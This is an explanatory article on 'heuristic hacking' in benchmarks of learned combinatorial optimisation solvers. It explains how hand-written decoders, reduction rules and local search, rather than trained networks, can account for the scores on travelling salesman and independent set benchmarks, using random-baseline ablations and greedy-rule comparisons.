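# Heuristic hacking in benchmarks of learned combinatorial optimisation solvers

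## How learned solvers are scored and what heuristic hacking means

Combinatorial optimisation is the study of how to find the best of a finite but usually enormous number of candidate solutions, such as the shortest delivery route or the cheapest set of warehouse sites. For most of the field's history, people wrote the solution methods by hand. Over the past decade or so, machine-learning researchers have tried to train solvers instead. They measure progress by running a trained solver on benchmark instances (an instance is one concrete problem, such as a particular list of cities) and comparing its solutions with the best on record.

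A good score on such a benchmark may reflect what the solver has learned. It may also come from hand-written search code that finishes the trained part's answer, or from memorised solutions that were already known. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) call scores of the last two kinds "heuristic hacking" in *FrontierCO*, a benchmark built on open and hard instances.

### Two problems, and why large instances are hard

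In the travelling salesman problem, the solver receives a list of cities and the distances between them, and must find the shortest tour, a route that visits every city once and returns to the start. The length of a tour that visits the cities in the order 1, 2, …, n is d(1,2) + d(2,3) + … + d(n−1,n) + d(n,1), where d is the distance between two cities. In machine-learning papers, the cities are usually random points in a unit square, and the distances are straight-line distances.

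With the starting city fixed, a tour can visit the other n−1 cities in (n−1)! orders. This counts each tour twice, once in each direction, so there are (n−1)!/2 different tours: 3 for four cities, 181,440 for ten, and about 6 × 10^16 for twenty. For an instance of 81,998 bars in South Korea, the number is roughly 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes, according to the University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea*.

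No computer could check all of those, but good solvers do not try to. Keld Helsgaun, who wrote the tour-finding program LKH, found a tour of the bars within an hour of receiving the data. The next day he found one about 0.09% shorter, which turned out to be optimal. Proving this took about 44 years of processor time over some three months, according to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*.

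To score solvers, a benchmark needs a reference solution for every instance. Sometimes the reference is a proved optimum. Every instance in TSPLIB, a standard collection of travelling salesman instances, has had a proved optimum since researchers solved its 85,900-city instance, which the University of Waterloo's *Optimal 85,900-Point Tour* describes. For an open instance, which has no proved optimum, the reference is the best-known solution. The best-known tour in the University of Waterloo's *World TSP*, for example, is at most 0.0471% longer than the optimum, and someone may still find a shorter one.

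In the maximum independent set problem, the input is a graph, which consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that join some pairs of them. The task is to find the largest independent set, meaning a set of vertices with no edge between any two. If the vertices are jobs and an edge joins two jobs that cannot run at the same time, the solution is the largest batch of jobs that can run together. A bad early choice can leave a solver with a much smaller set. For example, in a star graph where one central vertex has an edge to each of nine outer ones, a solver that picks the centre first can add nothing more and ends with a set of size 1, while the best set has size 9.

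Both problems are NP-hard, so a method that solves every instance in time polynomial in its size exists only if P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Independent sets are also harder to approximate than tours. When distances are the same in both directions and a detour is never shorter than the direct route, a simple method from the 1970s always finds a tour at most 1.5 times the optimal length. For independent sets in general graphs, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum unless P = NP.

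### Neural solvers and LLM agents

In a neural solver, a trained network proposes solutions or guides a search for them. Researchers train the network on large numbers of generated instances, either with good solutions to imitate (supervised learning) or with a reward for short tours (reinforcement learning). For supervised training, *Learning the Travelling Salesperson Problem Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Joshi, Cappart and colleagues, 2020) used 1.28 million small instances, each with an optimal tour from the exact solver Concorde.

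The trained networks do different jobs. Some build a tour one city at a time, with a fixed rule that blocks cities already on the tour. Others score every possible edge at once. A third kind makes some of the decisions inside a classical solver (one that people designed without machine learning), such as which part of the solution to discard and rebuild next, but doesn't produce solutions itself.

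An LLM agent is a language model that writes a solver program and revises it using feedback from running it. In Self-Refine, one of the agents that Feng and colleagues ran, the model starts from a plain-language description of the problem and a few lines of starter code. It writes a program, which runs on a small set of practice instances with a limit of 300 seconds. The model then receives the best program so far and its results, and writes another. After 64 rounds, the program that did best on the practice instances runs on the test instances without the language model, with up to an hour for each.

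### From instance to score

Sun and Yang (2023) introduced DIFUSCO, a neural solver that illustrates the whole chain. Its input is a list of city coordinates. The network is a diffusion model, which starts from a random selection of edges and refines it over a number of steps. The output is a heatmap, a table of scores for how likely each possible edge is to belong to the best tour. For an instance with 1,000 cities, the heatmap has 499,500 scores, one for each possible edge.

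The highest-scoring edges in a heatmap may not form a tour, because three of them may meet at one city or they may close into several small loops. Sun and Yang acknowledge that their model cannot guarantee a valid solution, and they add a decoder, a hand-written procedure that turns the network's output into one. The simplest decoder is greedy. It sorts the edges from the highest score to the lowest, as *Blackout DIFUSCO* (2025) explains, and takes each in turn unless that edge would give a city a third neighbour or close a loop before the tour includes every city. Some solvers also apply post-processing, which here means hand-written changes to the scores before the search uses them. For example, a designer might divide each score by the length of its edge to favour short edges, which is a sensible rule but one the network did not learn.

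Many decoders then improve the tour by local search, which repeatedly makes small changes and keeps those that shorten the tour. The simplest version for tours is 2-opt. It removes two edges, which leaves two separate paths, and rejoins them the other way round. It keeps the new tour if it is shorter, and repeats this until no such swap helps. DIFUSCO can use either 2-opt or Monte Carlo tree search, a more elaborate search that uses the heatmap to choose which changes to try. Once 2-opt has a starting tour, it uses only the distances and not the heatmap, so it would run just as well on a tour from any other source.

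The last step is to score the finished tour by comparing its length with the reference. The steps are similar for independent sets, except that the model scores vertices instead of edges and the decoder skips any vertex adjacent to one it has already chosen. An LLM agent needs fewer steps because the model outputs a program that does all the searching.

As early as 2016, *Neural Combinatorial Optimization with Reinforcement Learning* reported that searching at test time was crucial for getting close to the optimum. That search still used the network. One version sampled many tours from it and kept the shortest, and another continued training it on the test instances. Later solvers relied more openly on classical methods. *How Good Is Neural Combinatorial Optimization?* (2022) found that hybrids of a network and a classical search gave much better solutions than networks that built or improved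 tours without classical search, and that traditional solvers still outperformed the learned ones.

Citing earlier work, Joshi and colleagues warned that heavy sampling or local search at test time may hide a network's inability to handle instances unlike its training data. They limited their own experiments to greedy decoding and searches with at most 128 candidates.

### Two gap formulas

Papers on learned solvers report the final comparison in two ways, and the numbers are not interchangeable. Let c be the cost of the solver's solution and r the cost of the reference. The optimality gap, the usual measure in work on tours and vehicle routes, is

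g = (c − r) / r.

A tour twice as long as the reference has a gap of 100%, and one ten times as long has a gap of 900%. The gap has no upper limit and is undefined for an invalid or missing solution, so each paper needs a rule for counting failures.

Feng and colleagues use the primal gap, which comes from work on classical solvers:

p = |c − r| / max(|c|, |r|).

The score p is set to 100% when the solution is invalid or missing, or when c and r have opposite signs. Every valid solution to the problems here scores below 100%.

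For a minimisation problem with positive costs and a solution no better than the reference, the larger of the two values is c. The primal gap is then (c − r)/c. Since c = r(1 + g), this gives

p = g / (1 + g), and in the other direction g = p / (1 − p).

The two measures nearly agree close to the optimum, where an optimality gap of 1% is a primal gap of 0.99%. They differ more for worse tours, which look less bad when measured by the primal gap. An optimality gap of 100% is a primal gap of 50%, and an optimality gap of 900% is a primal gap of 90%.

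The conversion holds for single instances but not for averages. If a solver has optimality gaps of 0% and 100% on two instances, its mean optimality gap is 50%, which the formula would convert to a primal gap of 33.3%. Its actual mean primal gap is 25%, the average of 0% and 50%. Failures distort the comparison further because each one counts as 100% in the primal average.

In maximisation problems, by contrast, the reference has the larger absolute value when the solver falls short of it. For independent sets, Feng and colleagues use the negative of the set's size as the objective value, so a solver that finds 90 vertices where the best-known set has 100 has a primal gap of 10%, which equals the shortfall. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a solution to an open instance that is better than the reference also gets a positive gap, unless someone updates the reference first.

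### Four cities on a square

A four-city example can show the difference between a solver's score and what its network has learned. The cities A, B, C and D lie in order around the corners of a square with sides of length 1. Of the three possible tours, one follows the sides and has length 4. Each of the other two uses both diagonals and two opposite sides, so it crosses itself and has length 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. Each crossing tour has an optimality gap of 0.83/4, or 20.7%, and a primal gap of 0.83/4.83, or 17.2%.

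If a random-number generator replaces the network, a greedy decoder produces each of the three tours equally often, so the average optimality gap is two thirds of 20.7%, or 13.8%. Adding 2-opt reduces the gap to 0% every time, the same score a perfect network would get. In the crossing tour A–C–B–D–A, 2-opt replaces the diagonals AC and BD with the sides AB and CD, which gives the best tour, A–B–C–D–A. It repairs the other crossing tour in the same way.

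On larger instances, 2-opt usually stops at a tour that no single swap can improve but that is still longer than the optimum. A better starting tour can lead to a better final one, so a network may improve the result. We can't tell how much from the final gap alone, because we don't know where 2-opt would have finished from a random start.

### The definition and its two parts

Feng and colleagues define heuristic hacking while explaining why they chose difficult test instances. It occurs when neural solvers or LLM agents rely on hand-written decoding strategies or memorise earlier solutions, instead of "learning to solve the problem from first principles". The definition sets no threshold for how much reliance is too much. Read strictly, it would cover every solver that outputs a heatmap, since all of them need some hand-written decoder to produce a valid tour. It is more useful for asking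 how much of a score comes from learning, hand-written decoding or memorised solutions.

The definition covers two different behaviours. A solver that relies on hand-written decoding does solve the test instance, and would probably do about as well on a new instance of the same kind. Its score is real, but it is a mistake to credit that score to the network. A solver that has memorised a solution solves nothing at test time, and its score is little evidence of how it would perform on any other instance.

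Testing whether the decoder is responsible for a score requires a different experiment from testing for memorisation. To test the decoder's role, a researcher can run an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see what that part contributed. In this case, the researcher replaces the network's output with noise and leaves the decoder unchanged. The same ablation is a poor test for memorisation, because the score would collapse whether the network had stored the answers or learned to solve the problem. To test for memorisation, the researcher needs new instances whose solutions could not have been in the training data.

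### Scoring the solver and crediting the network

A disclosed decoder is a legitimate part of a solver when the question is how well the whole solver performs. A delivery firm that wants short routes has no reason to care whether a network or a swap rule shortened them. Hand-written rules are already accepted in solvers such as LKH, which consists entirely of them. The fair comparison is with other complete solvers given similar time and hardware.

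A problem arises when someone presents the same score as evidence of learning. Sun and Yang write in their abstract that neural methods have shown promise "without relying on hand-crafted domain knowledge", and report a gap of 0.46% on instances with 500 cities. The paper openly describes its decoding strategies, but the 0.46% measures the combined performance of the network and its decoder, so readers have no grounds for attributing it to the network alone.

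The distinction matters in practice because learned solvers are meant to reduce development work. Joshi and colleagues point out that building a specialised solver for a new or little-studied problem takes a lot of time and expertise, and a method that learned from instances could avoid much of that work. If most of a score on the travelling salesman problem comes from 2-opt or a stronger heuristic, the result gives little reason to expect success on a problem that has no comparable heuristic.

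A natural way to measure the network's contribution is to replace the trained network with noise, keep the decoder and time limit the same, and calculate how much the gap increases. The result depends on the decoder. In the four-city example, a perfect network improves on noise by 13.8 percentage points under greedy decoding, but by nothing when 2-opt follows. A strong search leaves less for any network to add, so a small difference under a strong decoder does not prove that the network learned nothing.

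### Recalling a solution and recalling an algorithm

The line between learning and hand-written search has to be drawn differently for LLM agents, because the language model writes all the search code and no person writes a decoder for it. But the model's training data probably included decades of published work on these problems, and it can use that work in two different ways that are often both called "memorising".

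In the definition of heuristic hacking, memorisation means recalling the solution to one instance, such as the order of the cities in the best tour of a known TSPLIB instance. A program could store that list and print it when the instance comes up. The list would no longer describe a good tour if the cities were renumbered, and it would be useless for a different instance.

A recalled algorithm is a procedure that works on any instance of the problem. Feng and colleagues found that the programs their agents wrote mostly used known methods. Two recurring ones were simulated annealing, a local search that sometimes accepts a worse solution to escape a dead end, and large neighbourhood search, which repeatedly removes and rebuilds part of the solution. Such a program searches for a solution to each instance, so renumbering the cities does not hurt its performance. Its score is a fair measure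 of the program and of the model's skill in choosing and implementing a method, but it is weak evidence that the model can invent one, because the central idea was already published.

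## Independent sets: a trained network replaced by random numbers

*Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Networks and Guided Tree Search* (Li, Chen and Koltun, 2018) describes a neural solver for the maximum independent set problem that combines a trained network with a tree search and two techniques from classical solvers. The solver matched a leading classical solver on a standard benchmark. In *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, Böther and colleagues (2022) replaced the network's output with random numbers, kept the rest of the solver, and got independent sets just as large. They also ran the test on a different learned solver, which performed far worse without its network.

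### From logic formulas to graphs

Most of the evidence comes from SATLIB, a library of satisfiability problems. Each problem is a logical formula whose variables can be true or false. The formulas that Li and colleagues used have about 400 clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "x is true" or "y is false", and at least one of them must hold.

Li and colleagues turned a formula into a graph by drawing a vertex for every condition in every clause. They joined the three vertices of each clause to one another, and joined any two vertices in different clauses whose conditions contradict each other. An independent set can then contain at most one vertex from each clause, and it can contain one from every clause only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula.

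All 40,000 formulas in the collection have such an assignment, so the largest independent set always has as many vertices as the formula has clauses. Li and colleagues counted a graph as solved only if the solver reached that number. A set of 426 vertices in the graph of a 427-clause formula therefore counts as a failure, although it is only 0.23% too small.

### How the guided tree search works

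Li and colleagues trained their network on 38,000 of these graphs, each with just over 1,200 vertices. The network gets no information about a vertex except its position in the graph. Each of its 20 layers combines the values at each vertex with those at the neighbouring vertices. The output is a probability map, which gives every vertex a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to belong to the best set.

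The network produces 32 maps at once because many graphs have several best sets. In a square with a vertex at each corner and an edge along each side, either pair of opposite corners is a best set. A network that produced only one map and was trained on both answers might output 0.5 for every vertex, which would not help the search choose between vertices. During training, only the map closest to the known solution counts towards the error, so the others can represent different solutions.

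The solver uses the maps as follows:

1. It shrinks the graph with the reduction rules described below.
2. The network produces 32 maps for the graph that remains.
3. For each map, the search sorts the vertices from the highest score to the lowest. It adds the top vertex to the independent set, rules out that vertex's neighbours, and continues down the list. It stops at the first vertex that it has already ruled out.
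4. If every vertex is now either in the set or ruled out, the solution is complete. Otherwise the search deletes the vertices it has dealt with and puts the rest of the graph in a queue of partial solutions.
5. The search picks a partial solution from the queue at random and returns to step 2.
6. Local search improves the complete solutions, and the solver returns the largest.

A good map should help through the stopping rule in step 3. If a map ranked all the members of a best set above every other vertex, one pass would finish the graph. A poor map leads to a conflict early, so each pass deals with only a few vertices. The search makes up for poor maps partly by trying many solutions. On a desktop computer, it produced up to 20,000 in ten minutes for a graph with 1,000 vertices, and up to 100,000 with several threads in parallel.

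### The two classical parts

Reduction rules shrink a graph but still let the solver work out the size of its largest independent set. The simplest rule applies to a vertex with only one neighbour. Some largest set must contain that vertex, because replacing the neighbour with it never makes a set smaller, so the solver can take the vertex and delete its neighbour. Another rule covers a vertex with two neighbours that have no edge between them. Some largest set contains either the vertex or both neighbours, so the solver merges all three into one vertex and makes the choice later.

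The local search removes one vertex from a finished set, adds two others, and repeats this until no such exchange is possible. Li and colleagues call this 2-improvement. It plays the same role for independent sets as 2-opt does for tours, and it does not use the probability maps.

Neither part runs by default in the paper's code. According to the instructions in Intel's repository for the paper, users add both from KaMIS, an open-source project for computing maximum independent sets (KarlsruheMIS, *KaMIS v3.2*).

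### What the 2018 paper credited to the network

The full solver solved all 1,000 SATLIB test graphs, with an average set size of 426.90 and a median time of 11.47 seconds on 16 threads. ReduMIS, the classical solver in KaMIS, also solved them all, in 47.79 seconds. Gurobi, a general-purpose classical solver for integer programs, solved 98.5%.

The same network also did well on other kinds of graphs without further training. On 40 hard instances with planted solutions (solutions built into the instances when they were made), it found the optimum for 62.5%, compared with 25% for ReduMIS. On ten social networks, the largest with more than 100,000 vertices, it found sets of the same size as ReduMIS.

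Li and colleagues called the network the "central component" of their approach. They suggested that its success across such different graphs may point to "universal motifs", patterns that recur in many kinds of graph and that their approach discovers. The solver's overall scores cannot establish this claim about learning.

Li and colleagues' own comparisons gave some reason for doubt. On the SATLIB test graphs, a classical greedy method averaged 403.98 vertices, and S2V-DQN, an earlier network trained by reinforcement learning, averaged 413.77. When Li and colleagues added their own solver's reduction and local search to both methods, the averages rose to 424.82 and 424.98, and S2V-DQN's lead shrank from 9.79 vertices to 0.16.

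They also ran an ablation on a separate set of SATLIB graphs, with one thread except in the last row.

| Version of the solver | Graphs solved | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction and local search, no tree search or diverse maps | 18.8% | 425.55 |
| The same with tree search | 59.2% | 426.52 |
| Full solver without local search | 42.4% | 426.41 |
| Full solver without reduction | 91.0% | 426.81 |
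| Full solver | 98.8% | 426.86 |
| Full solver, parallel threads | 100.0% | 426.88 |

Li and colleagues concluded that all the components contribute, but every version in the table uses a trained network. The best evidence that training helps is the rise from 59.2% to 98.8% when the network is trained to produce diverse maps, though this also compares two trained networks. The gain could come from the variety of the maps rather than their accuracy, and random numbers also provide variety.

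In the reviews of the paper that NeurIPS published (2018), a reviewer noticed the gap and asked for a version with the same time budget, reduction and local search, but with a random order of vertices in place of the network's. According to the reviewer's final comments, Li and colleagues replied that this version solved 12.7% of the graphs, far below their own result but above the 8.9% that S2V-DQN solved with the same help. They gave no average set size for it. The reviewer objected that the share of graphs solved favours methods that try many solutions, and that the methods differ much less in average set size.

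### The 2022 test

Böther and colleagues re-implemented the tree search and tested many configurations of it on small and large graphs, both synthetic and real. They built the tests into an open-source benchmark suite that runs learned and classical solvers through a common interface.

In its default form, without reduction or local search, the tree search found a solution for only 2 of 500 SATLIB graphs. The random choice from the queue may be part of the reason. Each expansion takes one partial solution out and puts up to 32 back, so the queue fills with solutions that have barely started. If none is complete yet, the average partial solution after n expansions has been through

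32/32 + 32/63 + 32/94 + … + 32/(31n + 1)

rounds of labelling. That is about 7.7 rounds after 1,000 expansions and only about 10 after 10,000. A graph that needs several dozen rounds may not get a complete solution before time runs out.

The failure is not inevitable, however. In *Learning What to Defer for Maximum Independent Sets*, Ahn, Seo and Shin (2020) ran the 2018 tree search without reduction or local search. It found independent sets averaging 418.1 vertices on SATLIB graphs, in about 20 seconds per graph. With both added, the average was 426.7.

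Böther and colleagues also got much better results from their trained network after adding reduction and local search, with an average of 426.25 vertices. Their main results compare this with an average of 426.48 for random values, an apparent advantage of 0.23 vertices for the random version. But the random version also used two optional changes to how the search manages its queue. In the full results in the appendix, a trained network with the same two options averaged 426.37, so about half of the apparent advantage came from the queue options.

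In the like-for-like comparison, random values beat the trained network by 0.11 vertices, or 0.026% of the set size. With eight threads, the trained network averaged 426.55 and random values 426.57. The trained network had no advantage, but differences this small are no reason to prefer random numbers. Li and colleagues suggested treating gains "on the order of 1" vertex as significant, and these are about a tenth of that or less.

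Böther and colleagues concluded that the network had not learned a meaningful representation of the solution structure, and that the search relied on algorithmic techniques such as graph reduction. The test cannot establish the first claim, because a strong search can hide what a network has learned.

### How the search can make the network irrelevant

A path of five vertices, numbered 1 to 5, illustrates both classical parts. Its largest independent set is {1, 3, 5}. Suppose a bad map ranks vertices 1 and 4 highest. The search takes both, which rules out 2, 3 and 5, and ends with a set of two. Local search then removes 4 and adds 3 and 5, which gives the largest set.

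Reduction solves the same path without any map. Vertex 1 has one neighbour, so the solver takes vertex 1 and deletes vertex 2. Vertex 3 now has one neighbour, so the solver takes vertex 3 and deletes vertex 4. The solver then takes vertex 5, the only one left.

Larger graphs usually keep a core that the rules can't simplify, and there the search has to choose vertices. Each choice removes vertices and leaves others with fewer neighbours, so if the solver applies the rules again, one arbitrary choice can determine many others. The local search repairs some of the remaining bad choices, and the solver keeps only the best of many attempts. A network can improve the final score only where these steps leave room for improvement.

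How much room there is depends on the graphs. Another of the 2018 reviewers suspected that reduction worked unusually well on SATLIB because graphs made from formulas are so structured, and doubted it would work as well elsewhere. The parts may also differ in importance. Böther and colleagues stressed reduction, but in the 2018 ablation, removing local search shrank the solution by 0.45 vertices and removing reduction shrank it by only 0.05. The solver kept the other part in each case, so neither figure shows what the network could do without any classical help.

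### Two random tests that disagree

The 12.7% in the 2018 reply is hard to reconcile with the 2022 result, because Li and colleagues found a clear advantage for their network over a random order and Böther and colleagues found none. A solver that reaches the optimum on 12.7% of the graphs misses at least one vertex on each of the others, so its average set size must be at least 0.87 below the optimum. The full 2018 solver reached the optimum on every test graph.

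The trained solver also did worse in 2022 than it had in 2018. Random values with eight threads averaged 426.57 vertices, so the optimum for those 500 graphs averages at least that much. The trained network averaged 426.37, at least 0.20 below the optimum, while the single-threaded solver of 2018 was only 0.02 below the optimum on the separate graphs that Li and colleagues used for their ablation. Differences in training, hardware or running time (up to ten minutes per graph in 2018) could explain this. Böther and colleagues concluded that the original results were not reproducible.

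Li and colleagues do not appear to have answered the criticism. Böther and colleagues tried to contact them without success, and Intel's repository, archived in September 2024, contains no response. Li and colleagues' reply to the reviewer, written four years before the criticism, remains the only defence of the network against a random baseline. It deserves some weight, but it is a single percentage recorded only in a reviewer's comments. The 2022 comparison is stronger evidence because it covers a full set of configurations.

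### A solver that does depend on its network

Böther and colleagues also ran the random test on Learning What to Defer, a solver that Ahn and colleagues introduced in 2020. Here the network was responsible for the solution quality. When random output replaced the network's, the average independent set on SATLIB shrank by about two thirds, from 423.48 vertices to 144.85.

This solver gives the network much more to decide. In each round, the network considers all the undecided vertices at once and puts each one in the set, leaves it out, or defers it to a later round. A fixed clean-up step then makes any two neighbours that are both in the set undecided again, before ruling out every undecided neighbour of a vertex that stays in. Ahn and colleagues trained the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each vertex added to the set and a bonus for varied solutions.

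The solver does well without local search, which is an optional last step. Ahn and colleagues reported that local search raised the average set size on SATLIB by 1.9 vertices, from 424.8 to 426.7, whereas reduction and local search together had added 8.6 to the tree search. On a synthetic graph with two million vertices, their solver without local search found a set of 915,887 in 276 seconds, while KaMIS took 3,637 seconds to find one of 909,988. Local search helped more on one collection of graphs from the website Reddit, where it raised the average from 292.6 to 303.5.

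The fall to 144.85 exaggerates what the network has learned. When the network leaves a vertex out, the solver never adds it back, even if none of its neighbours ends up in the set. Random output therefore discards many vertices that any sensible rule would have kept. The tree search never does this, because it rules out a vertex only after adding one of its neighbours. Differences in the hand-written code therefore partly explain why the same random numbers hurt one solver far more than the other.

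A simple hand-written rule is a more demanding baseline. The greedy method that Li and colleagues tested, which used no network, reduction or local search, averaged 403.98 vertices on their SATLIB graphs. The network in *Learning What to Defer* beats that figure by about 20 vertices rather than 279, which is still a substantial lead, although the two averages come from different test graphs. Later researchers have used both kinds of baseline. *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi, 2022) compared another network with greedy rules, and work on the travelling salesman problem has replaced a network's heatmap with one made entirely of zeros.

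## Learned solvers that behave like simple greedy rules

A network that affects the score, like the one in *Learning What to Defer*, may still have learned very little. Several learned solvers for independent sets do about as well as a simple greedy rule, and one of them mostly makes the same choices as that rule. Networks that build tours differ more from the simplest rule for tours, and researchers have started to describe the differences in short programs.

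### The degree-based greedy rule

The degree of a vertex is its number of neighbours. The degree-based greedy rule takes a vertex with the smallest degree, deletes it and its neighbours, recounts the degrees, and repeats until no vertices remain, without ever reversing a choice.

In a graph with six vertices, A to F, and the edges AB, BC, BD, CD, CE, DE and EF, A and F have one neighbour each and the other four vertices have three. If the rule takes A first, it deletes B. F still has only one neighbour, so the rule takes F and deletes E. C and D remain, joined by an edge, and the rule takes either one, giving a set of three vertices. No independent set can be larger, because the edges AB, CD and EF cover all six vertices and the set can contain only one end of each.

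The rule favours vertices with few neighbours because taking one rules out few others. If the vertex has only one neighbour, taking it is the same safe step as in the reduction rules that KaMIS uses. If it has more, the choice is a guess and can be wrong. For example, in one graph with seven vertices, vertex 1 has edges to 2, 3 and 4, while 5, 6 and 7 have edges to one another and to each of 2, 3 and 4. Vertex 1 has degree 3, vertices 2 to 4 have degree 4, and vertices 5 to 7 have degree 5, so the rule takes vertex 1 first. This deletes 2, 3 and 4, and the rule can then take only one of 5, 6 and 7. It ends with two vertices, while the best set, {2, 3, 4}, has three.

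### A dispute over a physics-inspired network

Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2021), in *Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks*, proposed a solver that trains a new network for every graph. The network assigns each vertex i a number pᵢ between 0 and 1, and training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

L = −Σ pᵢ + P Σ pᵢpⱼ

The first sum runs over all vertices and rewards a larger set. The second runs over all edges and adds a penalty P when both ends of an edge are in the set. With P = 2, taking one end of a lone edge gives L = −1, which is better than the L = 0 from taking both. After training, the solver rounds each number to 0 or 1 and removes one end of any edge whose ends are both still in the set. Nothing carries over from one graph to the next, so the training is a search for a solution to one instance.

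Schuetz and colleagues tested the solver on random regular graphs, in which every vertex has the same degree d. On graphs with up to a million vertices, it found independent sets about 92% as large as a theoretical upper limit for d = 3 and 88% for d = 5. They concluded that their solver "performs on par or outperforms existing solvers". For independent sets, however, they compared it with only one other algorithm, a method from 1992, on graphs with at most a few hundred vertices.

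Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi ran the degree-based greedy rule on the same kinds of graphs. For d = 5, it found sets 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million vertices, the greedy rule running on a laptop was more than 10,000 times faster than the network. Other classical methods did better still, with simulated annealing reaching about 98% of the upper limit for both degrees. Physicists estimate that the true optimum is 99% of that limit. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi argued that these graphs are too easy to reveal differences between good solvers, and proposed regular graphs with d above 16 instead. They also argued that a new solver should have to beat the greedy rule before anyone takes it seriously.

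In *Reply to: Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms* (2023), Schuetz and colleagues objected that sparse random graphs suit greedy rules unusually well, and that real networks have hubs and other structure that regular graphs lack. Their improved solver, which used a different type of graph neural network and P = 10, reached 94.7% of the limit for d = 3, about the same as the greedy rule, though a small gap remained for d = 5. Much of the original running time went into an inefficient check for edges inside the set. With a simpler check, total time grew roughly as n^0.8, where n is the number of vertices, compared with n^1.15 for the greedy rule.

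The reply shows that the first version understated what the approach could do, but matching a greedy rule on one type of graph falls well short of the original claim of outperforming existing solvers. The exponents also describe how running time grows, not how long a run takes. If both trends continued, a network that was ten times slower would catch up only when the graph was about 700 times larger. The trends can't continue indefinitely, because any solver that reads the whole graph needs time at least proportional to the graph's size.

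The physicist Stefan Boettcher made the same criticism about the maximum cut problem, where the task is to split the vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. In *Reply to: Inability of a graph neural network heuristic to outperform greedy algorithms* (2023), Schuetz and colleagues reported that the new type of network beat the simple greedy baseline. Boettcher then found that a greedy method with local search did about 2% better than the new network.

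The two sides still disagreed about dense graphs. Schuetz and colleagues expected networks to have the advantage there, and cited their own work on graph colouring as evidence. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi cited work in which a network did worse than classical methods at finding a hidden group of fully connected vertices in a dense graph.

### A wider comparison

*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) systematically varied the density of the graphs and tested many more solvers. The classical solvers were the degree-based greedy rule and two versions of KaMIS, of which ReduMIS was generally the stronger. The four neural solvers were Learning What to Defer, DIFUSCO, DiffUCO (also a diffusion model), and LTFT, which adds one vertex at a time. The paper also tested two solvers that run on graphics processors but use no learning. iSCO samples many solutions at random and gradually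 favours better ones, while PCQO applies gradient descent to a formula much like the one above, without a neural network.

Most of the test graphs were synthetic. Erdős–Rényi graphs place edges at random. Barabási–Albert graphs grow by joining new vertices mainly to well-connected ones, which produces hubs. RB graphs come from constraint problems designed to be hard. Wu and colleagues tested eight Erdős–Rényi or Barabási–Albert graphs for each combination of size and density, and added 100 graphs from each of two real-world collections.

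They trained each neural solver on 4,000 graphs, usually of the same kind as the test graphs, and allowed up to 96 hours on an Nvidia A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory (four for DiffUCO). The classical solvers ran on one CPU thread for at most 24 hours per graph. For the greedy rule and each neural solver, they kept the best of 20 attempts.

| Graphs | Greedy rule | ReduMIS | Learning What to Defer | LTFT | DIFUSCO | DiffUCO |
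|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 vertices, average degree 10 | 303.25 | 316.13 | 311.25 | 297.00 | 303.88 | 311.67 |
| Erdős–Rényi, 1,000 vertices, average degree 100 | 60.63 | 66.63 | 63.88 | 60.88 | 55.38 | 63.55 |
| Barabási–Albert, 1,000 vertices, average degree about 30 | 232.75 | 246.38 | 243.12 | 224.25 | 236.38 | 240.75 |
| RB, 800 to 1,200 vertices | 39.16 | 42.95 | 32.55 | 38.32 | 36.22 | 38.91 |

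The numbers are average set sizes. Wu and colleagues mark the DiffUCO result for degree 100 as coming from a network trained on other graphs.

No neural solver beat ReduMIS on any of the synthetic graphs. The best one came within 1.4% of ReduMIS on the sparse Erdős–Rényi graphs in the table, but fell 4.1% short on the dense ones and 9.4% short on the RB graphs. These results go against the expectation that neural solvers do relatively better on dense graphs, although Wu and colleagues did not test Schuetz and colleagues' solver. PCQO, the tested solver most closely related to it, did worse than the greedy rule on every Erdős–Rényi graph with 10,000 vertices.

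The greedy rule also beat all four neural solvers on the large RB graphs, but on the Erdős–Rényi graphs Learning What to Defer, the oldest of the four, usually beat the rule. LTFT stayed within about 2% of the rule on those graphs at 1,000 and 3,000 vertices. On the real graphs, nearly every solver did equally well, which suggests that those graphs were easy.

The smaller differences are less certain because eight graphs are a small sample, and Wu and colleagues ran the neural solvers with default settings and stopped some training runs at the time limit. The main table also gives the greedy rule an average of 77.50 on Erdős–Rényi graphs with 300 vertices and average degree 10, but the local-search results imply 91.62, so the lower number is probably an error. These problems are unlikely to explain ReduMIS's lead on large or dense graphs.

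Speed is the best argument for the neural solvers. *Let the Flows Tell* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2023) introduced LTFT, which took 4 minutes and 22 seconds on a test set of large RB graphs, while KaMIS took over two hours. But a greedy rule is fast too, and the paper included no greedy baseline for independent sets, although it had one for each of its other three problems. Readers could see that LTFT beat the earlier neural solvers, but they couldn't tell whether a much simpler method might do as well.

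### Adding local search

Wu and colleagues then improved the finished sets with 2-improvement, the local search that KaMIS uses. On Erdős–Rényi graphs with 3,000 vertices and average degree 30, DIFUSCO's sets grew by an average of 29.37 vertices, to 442.75. The greedy rule's sets grew by 4.24, to 456.12, LTFT's by 5.38, to 454.38, and Learning What to Defer's by only 0.75, to 474.00. ReduMIS, which already includes local search, found sets averaging 493.13 vertices.

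The search improved the weakest solver most, which narrowed the gap between DIFUSCO and Learning What to Defer from about 60 vertices to 31. None of the neural solvers matched ReduMIS, even with the search.

### LTFT and the greedy rule

LTFT builds a set the way the greedy rule does. At each step it takes one vertex, deletes its neighbours, and never reverses the choice. The only difference is that a GFlowNet picks the vertex. A GFlowNet is a network trained to produce solutions with probabilities proportional to a reward. In LTFT the reward for a set of size k is e^(k/T), where the constant T controls how strongly the network favours larger sets. A perfectly trained network would produce a particular set of 41 vertices e^(1/T) times as often as a particular set of 40. With a small T, it would nearly always find a best set, which the greedy rule can't do.

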